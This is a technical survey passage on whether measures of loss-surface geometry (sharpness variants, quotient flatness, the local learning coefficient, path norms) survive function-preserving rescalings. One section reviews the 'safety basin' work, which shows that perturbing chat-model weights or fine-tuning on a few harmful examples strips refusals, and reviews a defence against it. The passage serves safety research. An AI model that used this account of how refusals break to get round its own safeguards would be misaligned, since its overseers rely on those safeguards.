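Adaptive sharpness also depends on how confident a classifier is. Suppose a classifier has a single weight w and gives the correct class a logit of w and the other class a logit of 0. At w = 2, the cross-entropy loss is 0.127, and shrinking w by 10% raises the loss by 0.026. At w = 20, the classifier makes the same decision, but the loss is almost zero and the same 10% change raises it by only about 0.00000001.

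Scaling up the logits changes the network's function, since the probability of the correct class rises from 88% to nearly 100%. A measure can therefore be invariant under every symmetry of the network and still change when the logits are scaled. But test error depends only on which class the network predicts, and scaling doesn't alter that, so this sensitivity to scale is a nuisance when the aim is to predict test error.

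Andriushchenko and colleagues address this with a method from Tsuzuku and colleagues: they divide the logits for each input by their standard deviation across the classes before computing the loss. Both (2, 0) and (20, 0) then become (2, 0). But (0.2, 0) does too, so the normalization also removes real differences in confidence between inputs. Andriushchenko and colleagues report results with and without it, and neither set of results supports either hypothesis.

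### Invariant measures can rank models in opposite orders

Invariance alone is not enough to decide which measure to use. A simple model that shows why is the diagonal linear network, which multiplies each input coordinate by βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ and adds up the results.

Andriushchenko and colleagues choose the size of each weight's perturbation so that sharpness depends only on β, which makes it invariant under rescaling. At a minimum of the loss, under a simplifying assumption about the data, the average rise in loss is proportional to the sum of the |βᵢ|, and the worst-case rise is proportional to the largest |βᵢ|. For β = (1, 0, 0, 0), the sum and the maximum are both 1. For β = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the sum is 2 and the maximum is 0.5. So the first network is flatter by the average-case measure, but the second is flatter by the worst-case measure.

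Which ranking is more useful depends on the data. A small sum suggests good generalization when only a few input coordinates matter, and a small maximum does when all of them matter about equally. In 200 trained diagonal networks, the two kinds of sharpness could be inversely related. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that no sharpness measure correlates with better generalization for every data distribution.

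### What adaptive sharpness misses in attention

*Hide & Seek* (Da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) argues that the failure comes partly from the measure. Adaptive sharpness corrects for scale factors on individual weights, but not for the mixing of an attention head's internal dimensions.

An example, worked out here from the definitions, shows the difference. An attention head has two input features and two internal dimensions, and its query matrix W_Q and key matrix W_K are both the identity. The score p that a token with feature 1 gives to a token with feature 2 is the top-right entry of W_QW_Kᵀ, which is 0. If the loss is ½p², these weights are at a minimum. The table gives the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian there under three ways of measuring the size of a step.

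| How steps are measured | Both matrices the identity | Internal dimensions rotated by 45° | First dimension of W_Q times 10, of W_K divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight equally | 2 | 2 | 101 |
| In proportion to each weight | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Metric of da Silva and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All three columns describe the same function. In the first column, p can change only if a weight that is exactly zero changes, and adaptive sharpness never perturbs such a weight. After the rotation, every weight is about 0.71 or −0.71, so perturbations proportional to the weights can change p. Raw sharpness, by contrast, changes under the rescaling but not the rotation.

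The amount of redundancy depends on the number of heads. Da Silva and colleagues calculate that in a layer with one full-width head, half of the 4d² parameters are redundant. If H heads divide the width equally, then by the same count the redundant share is 1/(2H), or about 4% with 12 heads. Most directions in a real attention layer's parameter space therefore change the function.

### Geodesic sharpness

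Da Silva and colleagues define sharpness on a *quotient space*, in which each orbit is a single point. For the one-neuron network with positive weights, the quotient space is the line of positive products w₁w₂. This removes flat directions that exist only because many parameter settings describe the same function. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) likewise attributes part of the degeneracy of the loss surface to the representation rather than the predictor.

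Computers still store ordinary weights, so the calculation has to happen in the original parameter space. For two matrices G and H that matter only through the product GHᵀ, it goes as follows:

1. Choose a metric that respects the symmetry. Da Silva and colleagues try two. For a step (ξ_G, ξ_H), the "invariant" metric gives a squared length of Tr((GᵀG)⁻¹ξ_Gᵀξ_G + (HᵀH)⁻¹ξ_Hᵀξ_H), and the "mixed" metric gives Tr((HᵀH)ξ_Gᵀξ_G + (GᵀG)ξ_Hᵀξ_H).
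2. Remove the part of the step that runs along the orbit. What remains, the horizontal part, is perpendicular to the orbit under the chosen metric. In the one-neuron network, a horizontal step changes both weights by the same fraction.
3. Follow a geodesic, the equivalent of a straight line under the metric, in that direction.
4. Find the horizontal step of length at most ρ whose geodesic ends at the highest loss. Geodesic sharpness is the rise in loss at that point, averaged over batches of training data.

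In the one-neuron network at w₁w₂ = 1, a horizontal step of 10% in a straight line raises the product to 1.21. The same step along a geodesic raises it to 1.221 under the invariant metric and to 1.2 under the mixed metric. These values are the same wherever on the orbit the step begins.

Da Silva and colleagues know of no exact formula for the geodesics of attention matrices, so they approximate the endpoint as θ + ξ − ½Γ(ξ, ξ). The last term bends the path, and Γ comes from how the metric changes from point to point. Leaving this term out gives adaptive sharpness measures, and they report that including it is crucial for recovering the correlation with generalization. At an exact minimum the gradient is zero, so the term has no effect on the loss to second order. The term must therefore matter because the models are not quite at a minimum, or because the steps are large enough for higher-order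 terms to count.

The invariant metric requires inverting GᵀG, which can be nearly singular, so da Silva and colleagues add a small constant to its diagonal. This makes the invariance approximate, but they found that the results did not change as long as the constant was small. The method also assumes that any invertible matrix can mix queries and keys without changing the function, which is false for models with rotary position encoding. In those models, the second step would discard some directions that do change the function, so the method would need to use their smaller symmetry group.

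### A stronger correlation whose sign changes

Da Silva and colleagues tested the measure on 50 diagonal networks, the same 72 CLIP models and 35 of the BERT models. They correlated sharpness with the generalization gap, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues had focused on test error. A positive τ means flatter models have smaller gaps.

| Models | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic, invariant metric | Geodesic, mixed metric |
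|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal networks | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| CLIP on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| BERT on MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

The correlation is stronger than for adaptive sharpness in every row, and the choice of metric makes little difference. On ImageNet, a τ of −0.71 means that the sharper model has the smaller gap in about 85% of pairs, compared with about 70% for adaptive sharpness. The MNLI result is weaker. If sharpness and the gap were unrelated, τ for 35 models would typically vary by about 0.12 around zero by chance, so 0.06 is indistinguishable from no correlation, and 0.28 and 0.38 are probably real but modest. These correlations also concern small differences, because the models generalize almost equally well on ordinary MNLI data.

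The harder problem is that the sign of the correlation varies between tasks. The sharpest CLIP models have the smallest gaps, but among BERT models the flattest do. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the measure as a predictive tool until someone can explain it. Without knowing the sign for a new task, an analyst can't tell whether low sharpness predicts a small gap or a large one. They could find out by measuring the gaps of many models trained on that task, but then they would already have much of the information sharpness was supposed to provide.

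Training settings may explain some of the difference. The CLIP models vary in learning rate, number of training epochs and data augmentation. A low learning rate is associated with higher sharpness in these models, and it could also reduce the generalization gap by leaving the model less closely fitted to the training data. That would produce a negative correlation even if sharpness didn't affect generalization. The BERT models differ only in their seed, so the learning rate can't have this effect there. Da Silva and colleagues suggest studying the role of the data instead, which fits the lesson from diagonal networks that the right measure depends on the data.

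These results support both explanations for the failure of adaptive sharpness. Accounting for the attention symmetry probably recovers information that adaptive sharpness loses. But that information is about a relationship that changes direction between tasks, and making the measure invariant to more function-preserving transformations is not guaranteed to fix that.

### Rényi sharpness

*Rényi Sharpness* starts from the view that what matters is how unevenly curvature is spread across directions. The measure takes the eigenvalues of one layer's Hessian and divides each by their sum, giving shares pᵢ. It is the negative of the Rényi entropy of these shares,

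−H_α = (1/(α − 1)) · log Σ pᵢ^α,

where α controls how much the largest eigenvalues dominate. Multiplying every eigenvalue by 100 leaves the shares unchanged, so the measure is invariant when whole layers trade scale.

The paper proves invariance only for this case. Rescaling single neurons can change the measure, as its definition shows. Suppose an output neuron reads from two hidden neurons, and each of two training examples activates a different one with strength 1. With squared loss, the two eigenvalues are equal, and at α = 1.5 the measure is −0.69. If we scale the first hidden neuron's activation up tenfold and its outgoing weight down tenfold, the ratio of the eigenvalues becomes 100 to 1 and the measure becomes −0.03. General mixing inside an attention head changes the eigenvalues in a similar way.

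In tests on convolutional networks and a small vision transformer, Rényi sharpness correlated with the generalization gap more strongly than raw and adaptive sharpness did. However, the plots use the value of α that gave the highest correlation, which favours the new measure. The version computed from the whole network's Hessian also correlated with the gap, although it lacks the invariance of the single-layer version. So a measure can predict well among models with similar training without being invariant. This doesn't contradict the paper's position that invariance is necessary but not sufficient, because the paper's argument for requiring it is that training could end anywhere on an orbit. In the paper's account, invariance is insufficient because the many invariant quantities differ in how well they capture the spread of the eigenvalues.

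The paper's training experiments also give little evidence that more invariance means better generalization. A vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 reached 88.27% accuracy with ordinary gradient descent, 89.38% with sharpness-aware minimization, which uses raw sharpness, and 88.78% with the adaptive version of that method. A method based on an approximation of Rényi sharpness reached 89.58%.

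### Theorems about quotient flatness

*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) proves a link between invariant flatness and generalization under explicit assumptions. *Quotient flatness* is the trace of the loss's Hessian on the quotient space, so a smaller value means a flatter solution, despite the name. The theory uses squared loss and requires the network to fit every training example exactly. Quotient flatness then equals the squared length of the network output's gradient on the quotient space, averaged over the training examples.

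The argument has three steps. First, if a small displacement from the solution does not grow on average under one step of stochastic gradient descent, quotient flatness is at most 2B/η, where B is the batch size and η the learning rate. Second, low quotient flatness limits how fast the output changes as the input moves away from a training example. This holds because the first layer multiplies the input by its weights, so a change in the input has the same effect as a suitable change in those weights. Third, if the output changes slowly and most test inputs lie close to training examples, test error must be small.

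The last step needs the strongest assumptions. Small neighbourhoods around the training examples must contain most of the test data, and no single neighbourhood can contain too much of it. Within each neighbourhood, the network must be exactly a linear function plus a constant. The correct answer must also change slowly with the input. Miyagawa notes that the condition on the neighbourhoods is restrictive for diffuse, high-dimensional data. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, adds a term, so the formula for quotient flatness no longer holds.

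The first step is also about an idealised optimizer that computes gradients on the quotient space. Ordinary gradient descent uses gradients that change along an orbit, so the bound of 2B/η does not automatically apply to it.

Miyagawa checked the bounds on two-layer ReLU networks with four inputs and 25 training examples. All 28 networks that fitted the data satisfied the generalization bound. The test inputs came from small balls around the training examples, so the condition on the neighbourhoods held by construction.

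Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem gives only an upper limit on error. A flat solution must then generalize well, which is close to the weak hypothesis of Andriushchenko and colleagues, but a sharp solution may generalize just as well or better. The theorem is therefore compatible with the negative correlation among the CLIP models, and it doesn't predict the sign of the correlation for a new task.

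## Probing the surroundings of a trained model: the safety basin score and the local learning coefficient

Sharpness describes how the loss rises around a trained model. Two other measures also come from changing a model's weights and measuring the effect. The VISAGE score tracks a language model's refusals instead of its loss, and is meant to predict how easily fine-tuning will break them. It is invariant under rescaling of whole layers but not of single neurons. The local learning coefficient measures how complex a trained solution is. It is invariant under both kinds of rescaling, but for large models researchers can only estimate it by sampling, and the estimate does depend on scale.

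### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, start from the weights θ of a chat model and draw a random direction d with Gaussian entries. They then rescale the direction separately in each layer i:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) · ‖θᵢ‖

This gives the noise in each layer the same norm as the layer's weights. The perturbed model has weights θ + αd̂, so α = 0.1 moves each layer's weights by 10% of their norm.

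Peng and colleagues test each perturbed model on the first 80 prompts in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. An attack counts as successful if the response contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. In all four models, the attack success rate stays low while α is small and then jumps almost all at once. They call the low region the *safety basin*. Scores on exam questions change more gradually and trace differently shaped curves across models. The basin also appears with a second set of prompts and with a separate language model as the judge, and it is wider in the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 than in the 7-billion one.

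VISAGE is the average of 100 minus the attack success rate, with α drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5. A higher score means a safer neighbourhood. Peng and colleagues average over three random directions, after finding on one model that three gave nearly the same result as eight.

| Model | VISAGE, default system prompt | VISAGE, LLaMA-2's system prompt | Attack success, unperturbed, 520 prompts |
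|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-instruct | no default | 90.40 | 0.38% |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 85.32 | 85.32 | 0.19% |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 | 82.04 | 73.69 | 1.15% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 77.37 | 81.62 | 2.5% |

The rows follow the published ranking, which uses each model's default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's message), except for LLaMA-3, which has none and is given LLaMA-2's. The top of the ranking looks more reliable than the bottom. If all four models use LLaMA-2's prompt, Mistral and Vicuna swap places. The paper also gives Vicuna two different scores under its default prompt, 77.37 and 73.26, a larger difference than the gap between LLaMA-2 and Mistral.

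Two details of the definition also affect what a score means. First, the formula leaves out points where every attack succeeds. Taken literally, a model that refuses everything up to α = 0.1 and nothing beyond it gets the same score as one whose cutoff is α = 0.4. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and leave width to future work. Second, the keyword test counts any output without a refusal as a successful attack, including the strings of unconnected words that LLaMA-2 produces at α = ±0.5. Such output doesn't explain the edge of the basin, however, because at α = −0.25 the same model writes fluently and complies with a request for a tutorial on computer viruses.

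### From the score to fine-tuning

All four unperturbed models refuse nearly every request, so their attack success rates barely differ. VISAGE is supposed to add information about how safe the models are after fine-tuning. To test this, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2 and Vicuna on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples. On the 520 prompts, attack success rose to 85.2%, 90.2% and 95.4% for LLaMA-2, and to 89.2%, 94.0% and 96.7% for Vicuna. LLaMA-2, which has the higher VISAGE score, was slightly safer each time.

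This is weak evidence that VISAGE is predictive. With only two models, a score would order them correctly half the time by chance, and both models were badly compromised after ten examples. The unperturbed attack success rates also put LLaMA-2 ahead, so the experiment can't show that VISAGE adds any information beyond those rates.

The evidence better supports using the basin to describe what fine-tuning does. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2 on harmful data, saved a checkpoint after each pass through the data, and plotted the checkpoints on the line from the original to the final weights. Each pass moved the model further from the original weights until it left the basin. When they added 100 safe examples to 100 harmful ones, the model stayed in the basin and kept refusing harmful requests.

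Later work uses the basin to design training methods. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the basin is narrow. They define an "alignment direction" as the difference between an aligned model's weights and those of its unaligned base model. Moving the weights along this direction largely preserves refusals, but refusals soon disappear when the weights move in harmful directions, which are nearly orthogonal to it. Their method adds the penalty λ‖C⊥ΔW‖² to the fine-tuning loss, where ΔW is the change in the weights and C⊥ keeps only the part orthogonal to the alignment direction.

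In tests on LLaMA-2 with between 0% and 20% harmful data, the average share of unsafe responses was 21.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.1% with the penalty, while task accuracy was about the same. These figures measure behaviour, so they are valid whether or not the basin's shape is invariant. They support the training method, but they don't show that a basin score can be used to compare different models.

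The geometric argument behind the method is weaker. Yang and colleagues report an average cosine similarity with the alignment direction of 0.0006 for harmful updates and 0.0085 for random ones, and conclude that harmful updates are unusually orthogonal to it. But a formula that Peng and colleagues quote gives a typical similarity of about 0.00001 for random directions in a space of 7 billion weights. The reported figures therefore probably come from much smaller blocks of weights, and the difference between them is hard to interpret.

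### Which rescalings VISAGE survives

Peng and colleagues normalize each layer to remove the effect of scale, so that basins in different models can be compared. The results below follow from their formula. Peng and colleagues do not report testing the formula by rescaling a language model without changing its function.

Like adaptive sharpness, VISAGE does not change when whole layers are rescaled, because the noise in each layer scales with the weights, so each perturbed network computes the same function as before. This holds only if each "layer" is a single weight matrix. If the norm were taken over a whole transformer block, shifting scale between two matrices in the block would change the noise in each relative to its weights.

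Rescaling single neurons, however, changes how large the noise is relative to each neuron's weights. Suppose a layer has two neurons, each with incoming weights of norm 1 and outgoing weights of norm 1. The incoming matrix has norm √2, so its noise has norm α√2. If each neuron has many weights, the noise splits almost evenly and each neuron receives about α. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 raises the norm of the incoming matrix to √101, or about 10.05, so each neuron receives noise of about 7.1α. Relative to the norm of its incoming weights, the noise is now about 0.71α for the first neuron and 7.1α for the second. The outgoing weights show the reverse pattern.

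| Noise relative to the weights | First neuron, incoming | First neuron, outgoing | Second neuron, incoming | Second neuron, outgoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rescaling | α | α | α | α |
| After rescaling | 0.71α | 7.1α | 7.1α | 0.71α |

At α = 0.1, half of the weights now move by 71% of their size instead of 10%. To a first approximation, the combined disturbance to each neuron is about five times as large, so the basin should look about a fifth as wide, even though the unperturbed model still computes the same function.

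The size of the effect depends on how many neurons change scale. Multiplying one neuron in 10,000 by 10 raises the noise in the incoming matrix by about 0.5%, and the damage is mostly limited to that neuron's outgoing weights. Multiplying half of the neurons by 10 has the full effect shown in the table. Compression tools that equalise weight ranges channel by channel can rescale many neurons at once.

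The score does better under rotations, which change neither the distribution of Gaussian noise nor a matrix's norm. Rotating the residual stream, or the value and output dimensions inside an attention head, therefore leaves the expected score unchanged, provided the normalization gains were already folded in. The measured score may still vary a little because it uses only three sampled directions.

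A simple test would be to rescale the neurons between the up- and down-projections of a Llama-style model by random factors and recompute the score. With 80 prompts, 20 steps and three directions, this takes about 4,800 responses per model. A simple repair for these two matrices is to normalize the noise by the norm of each neuron's own incoming and outgoing weights. The factors then cancel, and the score stays the same under rotations of the residual stream. Attention heads would need separate treatment, because stretching their internal dimensions causes the same problem as rescaling neurons.

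Yang and colleagues restate the definition of the basin using a coarser normalization, which divides the whole direction by its length and ignores the size of the weights. Under this definition, even rescaling whole layers changes the basin. A score may not need to be invariant to predict what fine-tuning will do, however, because fine-tuning itself depends on scale.

### Counting directions with the local learning coefficient

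The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents it as a measure of a network's effective complexity. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through the volume V(ε) of parameter settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

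V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. If the loss depends on all d parameters and is quadratic in each, λ = d/2. Directions that don't affect the loss add nothing to λ, and directions along which the loss rises more slowly than a parabola add less than ½. A low coefficient therefore means that much of the neighbourhood has almost the same loss as the trained model.

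In the one-neuron network, trained as before to output 1 at x = 1, the low-loss settings form a strip along the curve w₁w₂ = 1.

| Loss tolerance ε | Width of the strip at (1, 1) | Width at (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.020 | 0.0028 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0020 | 0.00028 |

The strip is seven times narrower at the rescaled point, which is why that minimum counts as sharp. But when the tolerance ε falls by a factor of 100, the width falls by a factor of 10 at both points. The volume therefore shrinks like the square root of ε, and the local learning coefficient λ is ½ at both. The scaling is the same because the data determine only the product of the network's two parameters.

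Lau and colleagues prove this in general. Suppose a map φ sends one region of parameter space to another, is smooth, has a smooth inverse, and preserves the loss. By the change-of-variables rule, the new volume is the integral of |det Dφ| over the old low-loss region, where Dφ is the matrix of first derivatives of φ. Near the minimum this determinant lies between two positive constants c₁ and c₂, so

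c₁V(ε) ≤ Ṽ(ε) ≤ c₂V(ε)

Multiplying a volume by a constant doesn't change the exponent that describes how fast it shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero. The argument works only in that limit, because the volume at any fixed tolerance does change.

The proof covers smooth changes of coordinates as well as moves along an orbit. Rescaling neurons, mixing a head's internal dimensions, rotating the residual stream and mixing LoRA factors are all smooth and invertible, so the coefficient is invariant under all of them. None of the sharpness measures defined on ordinary weights is as broadly invariant.

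Even so, two settings that compute the same function can have different coefficients if no such map connects them. For example, the network f(x) = v · ReLU(x + b), trained to output 0 at x = 1, outputs zero for every input at both (v, b) = (0, 0) and (0, −2). Near the first point, the loss is about ½v², so λ = ½. Near the second, the loss is exactly zero because the neuron is inactive on the training example, so λ = 0.

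The coefficient also depends on the architecture. Lau and colleagues give the example of a model w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, which blends a simple function f₁ with a random lookup table f₂. The simple function has a coefficient of ½, while the lookup table has a coefficient of only 1/16 because the eighth power makes the loss extremely flat near w = 0. They therefore describe the coefficient as measuring the complexity of a particular model, not of the task.

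### Where the estimator brings scale back

Nobody can compute the volume directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues instead sample parameters w near the trained setting w* from the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

and use the estimate

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the samples − L(w*))

Here n is the number of training examples, β sets how strongly the samples favour low loss, and γ sets how strongly they stay close to w*. Without the γ term, every direction that changes a quadratic loss would add ½ to the estimate, however steep it is, because samples would spread further along shallow directions than along steep ones.

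The γ term breaks this cancellation because it measures ordinary distance. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the exact result for a quadratic loss whose Hessian has eigenvalues μᵢ:

λ̂ = ½ Σ nβμᵢ / (nβμᵢ + γ)

In the one-neuron network, the nonzero eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). With nβ = 30, the formula gives these estimates of a true value of ½:

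| Localization γ | Estimate at (1, 1) | Estimate at (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.083 | 0.45 |
| 30,000 | 0.0010 | 0.045 |

When the localization strength γ is small, the estimate is nearly invariant and amounts to a count of directions. As γ grows, it approaches nβ/(2γ) times the trace of the Hessian, which is raw sharpness multiplied by a constant, so rescaling can inflate it without limit.

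Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10 when sampling is unstable, and warn that a large γ can outweigh the loss. However, they use γ = 100 for their own small language model.

The step size is another source of scale dependence. The usual sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, takes gradient steps on small batches of data and adds random noise. For a quadratic loss, it is stable only if the step size η satisfies η(nβμ + γ) < 4 in the steepest direction. With nβ = 30 and γ = 1, the limit is 0.066 at (1, 1) and 0.0013 at (10, 0.1), so a step size of 0.01 is stable at the first point but diverges at the second. If the step size is too small, the sampler hasn't spread out by the end of the run and the estimate is too low, an error that is less obvious than divergence.

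*Preconditioning* addresses this problem by giving different weights different step sizes. Lau and colleagues used it to test invariance on small ReLU networks. They multiplied one layer by a factor and divided the next by the same factor, and found that the estimate stayed constant, up to statistical error, as the factor varied over eight orders of magnitude. But they set the preconditioner by hand from the known factor, so the test shows only that the estimator can recover the invariant value when the rescaling is known. They acknowledge that they did not test invariance in general, and that in practice the preconditioner has to be learned.

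A common way to learn it is RMSProp, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's size. In tests on individual attention heads, *From Global to Local* (2025) found that RMSProp gave more consistent estimates than the plain sampler across a thirtyfold range of step sizes. When the steps were too large, RMSProp failed visibly, whereas the plain sampler could return plausible but wrong values.

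RMSProp corrects only part of a rescaling. If the rescaling makes a weight ten times larger, its gradient becomes ten times smaller. An exact correction would multiply that weight's entry in the preconditioner by 100, but RMSProp multiplies it by only 10. Even a perfect preconditioner would only help the sampler reach its target distribution, which still contains the γ term.

### Estimates on language models

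In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated the coefficient for Pythia, a family of open language models with public training checkpoints, at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used RMSProp-style preconditioning with nβ = 30 and γ = 300. With these settings, the quadratic formula implies that a direction contributes at least ¼, half of its maximum of ½, only if its curvature is at least 10. The estimates were in the hundreds, which they call unrealistic for models of this size. They also found the estimates sensitive to β, although in theory its effect should cancel. They therefore compare only checkpoints of the same model, with the sampler's settings held fixed.

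As an independent check on the estimates, they rounded each model's weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss rose by 0.5. Over a large range of checkpoints, the number of levels needed to keep the loss increase below that threshold grew linearly with the estimated coefficient (R² ≥ 0.98).

This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both quantities rise during training, and the number of levels looks much the same plotted against training steps. It also can't show that the estimate is invariant, since rounding depends on the scale of the weights too. Urdshals and colleagues also tested the effect of adding noise to the weights. When the noise was proportional to each weight, models with higher estimates mostly tolerated less of it, as the theory predicts. The pattern was less clear when the noise had the same absolute size for every weight, and they suspect this is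 because the size of the weights changes during training.

Ji and colleagues found that in Pythia-1B, sampling with the standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the neighbourhood of the trained model. When localization was strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected almost nothing but the γ term.

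They instead perturbed one attention head or MLP at a time and accepted only samples that nearly preserved the predictions. Within that region, curvature accounted for almost all of the estimate, and the correction for higher-order effects was typically about 0.03% at one representative setting. The estimate also never levelled off at a fixed number of directions. At the upper end of the range they studied, raising nβ/γ by a factor of 100 increased the estimate by a factor of about 16.

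Ji and colleagues measure each displacement relative to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix at the final checkpoint. VISAGE uses essentially the same normalization. If the reference sizes are recomputed after a rescaling, this normalization cancels a factor that applies to a whole matrix but not factors that differ between neurons. Ji and colleagues list their fixed coordinates as one of the study's limitations.

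Estimating the volume itself avoids the γ term. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) does this, and one reason it gives is that the localizing term is ad hoc. Its method also needs far fewer samples. But a local volume at a fixed tolerance still changes when the network is rescaled, as the width of the strip does in the one-neuron example.

Ji and colleagues also tried a measure that avoids weight coordinates. They multiply the output of a head or MLP by 1 + g and measure how quickly the model's predictions change as g moves away from zero. They show that changes of basis between a head's value and output matrices don't affect this measure, because they don't alter the head's output. Across training checkpoints, the measure's partial rank correlation with the effect of deleting the component was 0.98, compared with 0.15 for the trace of the curvature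 in weight coordinates. A close match is expected, since deleting a component is the same intervention with g = −1.

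## Weight norms and distances between models

A weight norm requires neither data nor perturbed copies of the model, which makes it simpler than sharpness, VISAGE or the local learning coefficient. The most common norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Researchers use it as a rough indicator of a network's complexity. They also apply it to the difference between two models' weights to judge how far apart the models are.

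### Norms and path norms

A ReLU network with a small weight norm can only produce outputs that change slowly with the input, but a large norm doesn't mean that the outputs change quickly. For example, the one-neuron network's squared norm is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), but it computes the same function at both because the product w₁w₂ is 1.

*Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (Terin, 2026) separates two quantities for each neuron in a ReLU layer. Rescaling leaves the product of the neuron's incoming and outgoing norms unchanged, but can set their ratio to any positive value. Ignoring biases, the rescaled version of the network with the smallest squared norm is the one where each neuron's two norms are equal. That minimum is twice the sum of the products, and an analyst could report it instead of the raw norm. Terin applied 200 random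 rescalings to a trained network with 20 hidden neurons, and the average change in output never exceeded 1.14 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is rounding error.

In deeper networks the product of norms is no longer invariant, because one neuron's outgoing weights are among the next layer's incoming weights. Path norms are invariant in these networks too. A path runs from one input through one neuron per layer to the output. The path norm multiplies the weights along each path, takes the absolute value, and sums the results over all paths. Each hidden neuron on a path contributes one incoming and one outgoing weight, so its scale factor cancels.

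Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

| | Original | First neuron rescaled by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron: incoming; outgoing | 1, 2; 3 | 10, 20; 0.3 |
| Second neuron: incoming; outgoing | −1, 1; −2 | −1, 1; −2 |
| Absolute path products | 3, 6, 2, 2 | 3, 6, 2, 2 |
| Path norm | 13 | 13 |
| Squared norm | 20 | 506.09 |

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, but the calculation doesn't require listing them. Replacing every weight with its absolute value and setting every input to 1 gives hidden activations of 3 and 2, and an output of 3 · 3 + 2 · 2 = 13. This result also bounds the network's sensitivity. If no input coordinate changes by more than δ, the output changes by at most 13δ.

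*A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) extends path norms to ReLU networks with general wiring and max-pooling. It proves a bound on generalization error that shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of training examples and matches or improves on the sharpest earlier bounds of this type. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) examines whether rescaling invariance can help with bounds that are correct but too loose to be informative.

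Comparing two networks path by path gives an invariant distance. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) adds up the absolute differences between corresponding path products and proves that this sum, times the largest input coordinate (or 1 if that is larger), bounds the difference in outputs. The ordinary distance from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) is 9.04, and to (1, 1.1) it is 0.1. The path distances are 0 and 0.1, which is the right order because only (1, 1.1) computes a different function from (1, 1). The bound requires that corresponding weights not have opposite signs, since (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same path product but compute ReLU(x) and −ReLU(−x).

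Path norms also ignore cancellation, so ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) has a path norm of 2 even though it is zero everywhere. They rely on ReLU's scaling property, which SwiGLU gates and softmax attention lack, so there is no ready-made path norm for current language models.

### Weights that feed a normalization layer

If a normalization layer directly follows a weight matrix, even a small norm guarantees nothing about the function. Suppose the matrix produces the vector (3, 4). Its root-mean-square size is 3.54, so RMSNorm turns it into (0.85, 1.13). Multiplying the matrix by ten produces (30, 40), which RMSNorm turns into the same vector. Apart from the effect of RMSNorm's small constant, the matrix's norm can take any positive value without affecting the function. The path norm also grows tenfold, so it has the same problem. Only the matrix's direction, meaning the matrix divided by its norm, affects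 the function.

Some language models, including Qwen3, normalize each head's queries and keys before taking their dot product, so the norm of a head's query matrix is meaningless in these models. But the residual stream adds up contributions from many matrices before the next normalization, so multiplying one such matrix by ten increases its share of the sum and changes the function the model computes. Its norm is therefore meaningful only relative to the other contributions.

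### Distances between two models

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so neuron 500 of the fine-tuned model normally still corresponds to neuron 500 of the base. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) explains why this correspondence survives long training. The loss is constant along an orbit, so its gradient has no component along the orbit. For symmetries that preserve distances, such as rotations, idealized gradient descent therefore does not move the model along the orbit from its initial position. AdamW, the standard optimizer, adjusts each weight separately, so its updates do not exactly preserve rotational symmetry, but Zhang and Goldstein could still match models that had been trained with it on trillions more tokens.

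The distance from a base model is therefore partly meaningful, if it is measured relative to the size of the weights. If fine-tuning moves the one-neuron network from (1, 1) to (1, 1.1), the second weight changes by 0.1, or 10%. Rescaling both models in the same way, to (10, 0.1) and (10, 0.11), reduces the change to 0.01, which is still 10%. As with VISAGE, the distance has to be normalized neuron by neuron to cancel rescaling factors that differ between neurons. Even this normalization doesn't help if a compression tool has rescaled only the fine-tuned copy. The distance between (1, 1) and (10, 0.11) is 9.04, nearly all of it due to the tool.

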